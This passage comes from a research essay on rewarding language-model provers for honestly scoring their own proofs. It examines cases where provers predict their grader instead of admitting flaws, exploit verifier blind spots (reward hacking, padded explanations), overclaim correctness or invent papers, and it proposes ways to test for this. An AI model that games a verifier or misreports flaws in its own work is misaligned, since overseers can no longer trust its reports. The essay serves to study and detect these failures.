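Under DeepSeek's design, admitting the flaw has the higher expected reward only if the verifier finds such flaws more than about 53% of the time, while 10% is enough under the confession design. Lowering this threshold is probably the most useful idea that proof training could borrow from OpenAI, and it matters more than separating the rewards. It doesn't help with flaws that the judge would almost never find, as the last row shows.

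A judge that reads the admission "step 4 assumes what it should prove" may start to see a problem in a sound step, so a generator could earn the reward by inventing faults in correct proofs. DeepSeek's arrangement guards against this better, because the verifier has to mark the proof down before reading the claimed fault. Developers could combine the two approaches by first scoring the proof without the admission, then letting a second judge read the admission and reward it if the fault is real. The second judge would need training on invented faults as well as real ones.

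### Cheating and honest mistakes

The easiest-path argument is about a model that cheated and knows it. Some proofs contain this kind of fault, such as a lemma that the generator failed to prove and then called clear. A confession reward should work fairly well here, because the generator knows where the gap is and a judge can confirm it by asking for the missing argument. Barak and colleagues note that the confessing model can draw on the internal states it had while writing its answer, which an outside reader can't see. They haven't yet tested whether this makes a model's confessions about its own work more accurate than its reports on another model's.

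Perhaps more often, a generator overlooks the gap in its proof. It divides by a quantity that might be zero, or treats a special case as the general one, and nothing in its reasoning marks the step as doubtful. OpenAI's results suggest that confessions are least reliable for this sort of mistake. The model would honestly but wrongly report that it had met every requirement.

Whether training can help then depends on which errors the generator would recognize if it checked its proof again. Wang and colleagues make a distinction that is useful for proofs. They count a false statement as a lie if the model would generally recognize it as false, even if it was confused when it made the statement, but they don't count a genuine error. Their reason is that developers can hope to detect such a lie using only the model that wrote it, by getting the model to consider directly whether the statement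 is true.

If Marks's explanation of OpenAI's results is right and confession training mainly makes a model more thorough, the training could help a generator find more of the gaps it would recognize on a second look, even if it did nothing for honesty. The improvement may be smaller than in the word-count task, because a model can count words by numbering them one at a time, but no comparable routine exposes a missing case in a proof.

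Rewarding honesty cannot reveal an error that the generator has no information about. If the generator would accept a faulty step every time it read it, it would report that the step is correct whether or not it was being honest. Only a checker that doesn't make the same mistake can find the error, and a verifier that started as the same model may make it too.

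## How could one tell an honest prover from one that predicts its grader?

If DeepSeek measured how often its generator's self-scores match the verifier's scores, a high rate wouldn't show that the self-scores are honest. The less accurate of two models can even have the higher rate. The most informative cases are flawed proofs that the verifier passes, because there an honest self-score can differ from a prediction of the verifier's score.

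### Two hundred invented proofs

The numbers in this example are invented. Models A and B each write 200 proofs, of which 120 are sound and 80 have a fatal flaw. For each model, the verifier passes all the sound proofs, rejects 60 of the flawed ones and passes the other 20. Both models label all their sound proofs correct, but their assessments of the flawed ones differ.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
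| Admits flaws that the verifier caught | 60 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Admits flaws that the verifier missed | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Flawed proofs declared correct | 18 | 12 |
| Agreement with the verifier | 99% | 90% |
| Agreement with the truth | 91% | 94% |

Model A agrees with the verifier more often, but B is more accurate and makes a third fewer false claims of correctness. If the meta-verifier gave every self-analysis full marks, DeepSeek's self-assessment reward would average 0.238 for A and 0.216 for B, so training would favor A's way of reporting.

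The evidence about honesty comes from the 20 proofs with flaws that the verifier missed, only a tenth of all the proofs. A developer who used the verifier to judge the prover's self-assessments would count every honest admission of these flaws as an error.

### Why silence is hard to interpret

Model B's admissions are good evidence of honesty. B reported 14 flaws that the verifier missed, which a model accurately predicting the verifier's score would have left out. It also endorsed every sound proof, so it can't have found these flaws by rejecting proofs at random. A tester would still have to check that B named the real flaw each time.

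Model A's failure to report 18 flaws that the verifier missed is more ambiguous, because A may also be unable to recognize them. To show that a model is predicting its grader, a tester needs a flaw that the verifier misses and evidence that the model can recognize that flaw.

### Expert grades for proofs that the verifier passed

The most direct way to find missed flaws is to have mathematicians grade the proofs that the verifier passed. In the example, they would have to read 140 proofs to find 20 flawed ones, or 7 for each. With a better verifier, they would have to read more proofs to find each flawed one. If it missed only 4 of the 80 flawed proofs, they would have to read 124 proofs to find them, or 31 for each.

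Experts make mistakes too. If an expert wrongly rejected 5% of the 120 sound proofs, that would add 6 false cases to the 20 real ones, and a model that had honestly endorsed those 6 proofs would seem to have overclaimed. Requiring two experts to agree would remove most of these errors.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had two annotators grade 48 olympiad solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. None of the 20 language models tested matched the human grades as closely as the annotators matched each other. Since even experts may disagree about whether a small omission deserves a 0.5 or a 1, a test of honesty should concentrate on fatal flaws.

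Agreement among several models can't replace the experts. To collect training data for proof verifiers, Yang and colleagues kept only proofs that got the same verdict in all five judgments by three models. They then had people check samples from 30 batches, each with its own source of problems and method of writing proofs. They discarded 12 batches because the unanimous verdicts differed too often from people's judgments. In the other 18, the verdicts matched people's 94.3% of the time on average.

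The problems should also be new, so the generator can't reproduce a published proof. For *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) used ten new questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted for a short time.

### Can a second verifier find the missed flaws?

A second verifier that played no part in training can check far more proofs than experts can. It should come from a different model family. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a grader built on o3 misjudged 28.9% of o3's own solutions, compared with at most 23.3% for the other models' solutions. The grader also often treated a fatal gap as a missing justification and gave partial credit.

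Checking each step of a proof separately may also help. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested an agent that does this. The agent rejected a shortened version of a flawed research proof in nine of ten runs. In the other run, it marked the bad step as valid without checking it carefully. It also failed to validate a sound proof in three runs, and succeeded only after the researchers supplied an implicit assumption and a sketch of the solution. Experts would therefore have to confirm each reported flaw before it counted against the generator.

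Even a different model family may share the first verifier's blind spots. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The model judged its own answers without an answer key and was then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. Over two rounds, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy, measured against a key withheld from training and from the judge, stayed at about 0.20. When Zhou replaced the judge's verdict with exact matches to the key, the pass rate did not inflate, so the judge's reward had caused the inflation.

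Zhou then had other models judge the same answers. The table shows the run with the least inflation out of three.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted in the first round | Wrong answers accepted in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, judging its own answers | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Judges from all three families accept | 44% | 55% |

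The other judges often accepted the same wrong answers as the training judge. Training against all three families at once still raised the share of wrong answers accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in that reward, from 56% to 85%. So a second verifier could find some of the flaws a generator missed but still pass many of the most convincing ones.

Zhou made the problem worse on purpose by preventing the model from reasoning before it answered. With ordinary reasoning, the pass rate exceeded accuracy by only 0.09 to 0.13. There is also an upper limit on this gap. If a model's accuracy is a, and its judge accepts a share f of the wrong answers and rejects a share r of the right ones, the gap is

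(1 − a)f − ar.

The gap between the verifier's pass rate and the share of sound proofs, a, can't be larger than 1 − a, the share of unsound proofs. In the 200-proof example, the verifier passes 70% of the proofs but only 60% are sound, so the gap is 0.10. This comes from the 40% of proofs that are unsound, a quarter of which the verifier passes (0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10). A generator therefore has the most room to exploit its verifier on hard problems, where most of its proofs are unsound.

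### Flaws that testers know in advance

Testers can plant errors in proofs instead of searching for missed flaws. Ospanov and colleagues started with correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO, picked a target grade and inserted errors that would lower the score to that grade under the marking scheme. They also automated this with TROJAN, a system in which one model inserts the errors, then criticizes and revises the result until it passes several checks in a row. When experts graded 50 of these solutions, the intended grade was within one point of theirs about 83% of the time.

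Developers could test a generator by planting errors of a kind its verifier often misses and keeping only the altered proofs that the verifier passes. The generator would then write a self-analysis of each proof as if the proof were its own. Because the generator didn't make the errors, it may not notice them. Developers could therefore add a counterexample to a lemma the proof uses to the generator's private reasoning. If the generator still declared the proof correct, it would be much less likely to have simply missed the error. But a model may treat inserted text differently from its own, so the result might not apply to ordinary proofs.

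False theorems are an easier source of labels that are certain to be correct. Every supposed proof of a false statement is flawed, so a self-score of 1 is always an overclaim. MathArena's altered statements could be used this way if the models also graded their own proofs. Testers could then ask the generator, in a separate conversation, whether the statement is true. If the answer is no but the generator gave its proof full marks, the self-score contradicts that answer. The full marks might only reflect deference to the user who asked for a proof, so the original request should mention that the statement may be false.

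Formal checking can settle some steps. If a proof relies on an inequality, a program can search for numbers that violate it, and Lean can confirm the counterexample, which proves the step false. But a model's failure to prove the step in Lean is weak evidence of a flaw, since models often fail to formalize correct arguments.

### Asking about the same step in another context

When testers find a flaw that the generator didn't report, they can start a new conversation, show it only the disputed step and its assumptions, and ask whether the step follows, without mentioning a score or who wrote the proof. Suppose Model A rejects 15 of the 18 flawed steps it hadn't reported. It can evidently recognize most of these flaws, so inability doesn't explain the omissions. If it rejects only 1 of the 18, the omissions were probably honest oversights.

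Even 15 rejections wouldn't prove that A was predicting its grader. Zhou found that a model can accept an error in one context and reject it in another without being rewarded for hiding the error. Qwen3-4B accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when the prompt told it to recompute the answer before judging, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first, with the proposed answer still in view. The model could solve 93% of the problems by itself, but the proposed answer had swayed its judgment. A generator's own proof could sway its self-assessment in the same way.

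One test compares how often the generator admits flaws that the verifier catches and flaws that it misses, using flaws the generator recognizes equally easily in a new conversation. If the generator is merely swayed by its own proof, it should overlook both kinds about equally often. If it regularly admits the caught flaws but not the missed ones, its reports are following the verifier.

The most convincing experiment would train two copies of a generator with different verifiers and keep everything else the same. One verifier would accept the phrase "the remaining cases are similar" without checking those cases. The other would check the cases but accept any unproved lemma that the proof calls standard. If each copy stopped reporting the flaw that its own verifier misses, but still recognized both kinds of flaw in a new conversation, the reward would be the likely cause.

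This would be feasible with a model the size of QED-Nano. It would take less compute to describe different graders to an already trained generator and check whether its self-score for the same proof changes. The proof should have a fatal flaw. Otherwise, an honest generator might reasonably give it a lower score when the grader requires more detail. Shao and colleagues report no test of this kind.

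### Training runs with an independent check

Several studies, including Zhou's, have compared a model's training reward with the verdicts of better judges or with ground truth. None of them rewarded a model for assessing its own proofs accurately. They show how models learn to write answers that exploit a verifier's mistakes, which is related to overclaiming but not the same.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and scientific questions. A verifier checked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 training steps, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the criteria that the verifier had newly credited. The researchers counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

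| Training verifier | Wrong credits in medicine | Wrong credits in science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The stronger verifier greatly reduced exploitation but didn't end it. Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. In about a third of the wrong credits, the answer left something out and the verifier treated it as present. A proof verifier that did this would pass proofs with missing steps. The true rate of wrong credits may be higher than the table shows, since the three checking models could share some of the verifier's errors.

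Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They measured how much less likely the model's responses became when the criteria were removed from its prompt. With the weak verifier, this measure stopped improving at about the same time as the checking models' scores, while the training reward kept rising. What Moya and colleagues proved about training records is a reason not to rely on such a measure alone, but the measure could help developers decide when to call in experts.

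*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task for which a program can determine exactly whether an answer is correct. A set of rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. A four-billion-parameter model had to explain each decision by naming the features responsible. The researchers trained it against several flawed verifiers and also scored every training response with an exact checker, whose scores did not affect the reward.

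One verifier checked whether the named features were enough to determine the decision but didn't penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, naming about eight of the ten features on average late in training. In one run, the verifier's score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. With the exact checker as the reward, the true score rose to 0.871 on average. Using a language model as the verifier did no measurable harm (the true score was 0.865), but the team tried this only once.

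Arunkumar and colleagues also audited the verifiers by measuring how often each preferred the worse of two explanations. The verifier that ignored irrelevant features made this error 21% of the time. The error rate, together with whether a verifier was too generous or too harsh, helped predict how training would go wrong, but it didn't reliably predict how much damage would follow. In ten repeat runs with different software and settings, the verifier with the 21% error rate lowered the true score by 0.02 to 0.10 compared with exact rewards, much less than the 0.22 in the original experiment.

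DeepSeek could audit its self-assessment reward in the same way before training. For each flawed proof, it would need one self-analysis that admits the flaw and one that declares the proof correct. It could then count how often the false one gets the higher reward. In the 200-proof example, this would happen for 20 of the 80 flawed proofs, or 25%.

Some exploitation is obvious to a human reader. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learned to fool a small judge on GSM8K with extra brackets and HTML tags. The wrong answers in Zhou's experiment, however, were cleanly written, and a reader would have to check the arithmetic to find the errors.

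A proof could also include remarks intended to influence its grader. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Kong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write proofs with the help of a textbook, using a prompt that tells the grader to disregard "verifier-targeting language" and any instructions inside a proof. The paper reports no proofs that contained such remarks, so the rule may be only a precaution. The model's proof accuracy rose from 51.5% to 79.5%, but GLM-5.2 graded the proofs in both training and the final test, so an independent grader would be needed to show how much of that gain is real.

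### What experts have found in current provers

Expert grades show that recent models overclaim, but not whether the models recognized their errors. For *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians write research-level problems and grade the solutions without knowing which model had produced them. In results since added to the benchmark, GPT-5.4 fully solved 49% of the problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro 46%. The models almost never declined to attempt a problem, and they tended to present convincing but incorrect proofs instead of saying they were stuck.

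*QEDBENCH* (2026) reports experts' comments that some models invented plausible research papers and impossible constructions when they couldn't find a standard argument for a university-level proof. Invented papers would make good test cases because testers can easily check whether a paper exists. They could then ask about the paper in a new conversation and see whether the model still claims it is real.

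Research contests provide expert grades that could be used to test self-assessment. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an agent system that entered the First Proof challenge, where referees judged its solutions to six of the ten problems correct or in need of only minor revisions. Organizers of such a contest could ask each system to score its own solutions before the referees grade them. Comparing the scores with the grades would show how often a system overclaims, but only a system's developers could compare its self-scores with those of the verifier used in its training.

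### When a prover claims no solution

Models have declined to claim success in a few documented cases. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Solved and Unsolved Problems in Graph Theory* (2026) describes a model that failed to prove an open problem and didn't claim to have solved it. When the researchers asked the model to evaluate its attempt, it identified incomplete reasoning, and an expert considered this assessment reasonable and honest. But this was a single problem, and the model had no apparent reward for hiding its failure.

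Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, writes a solution, checks it and revises it until it finds no more errors, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). *RMA* (2026), which compares research agents, reports that Aletheia has no released solution for four of the First Proof problems. A solution might be missing because the agent rejected all its attempts, because it ran out of time, or because its developers withheld the result. A missing solution is evidence of accurate self-assessment only if the agent rejected its attempts.

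How much we can learn from a system's refusal to submit a proof depends on the scoring rules. The overall comparison in *RMA* counts a missing solution as a failure, so a system would gain nothing by withholding a bad proof. In the October round of First Proof, however, a wrong solution could lose points. Anthropic's system Siege may have left five problems unanswered because it judged its attempts to be wrong, or because it expected the referees to reject them. Both reasons usually lead to the same decision when experts do the grading.

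For a generator trained with DeepSeek's reward, the most informative refusal would be on a flawed proof that the verifier would have passed, because the generator would lose the 0.24 for self-assessment by admitting the flaw. Experts should also grade the attempts that a prover withholds. If many of those attempts are sound, the prover may be too cautious, and its refusals are weak evidence that it can recognize a bad proof.
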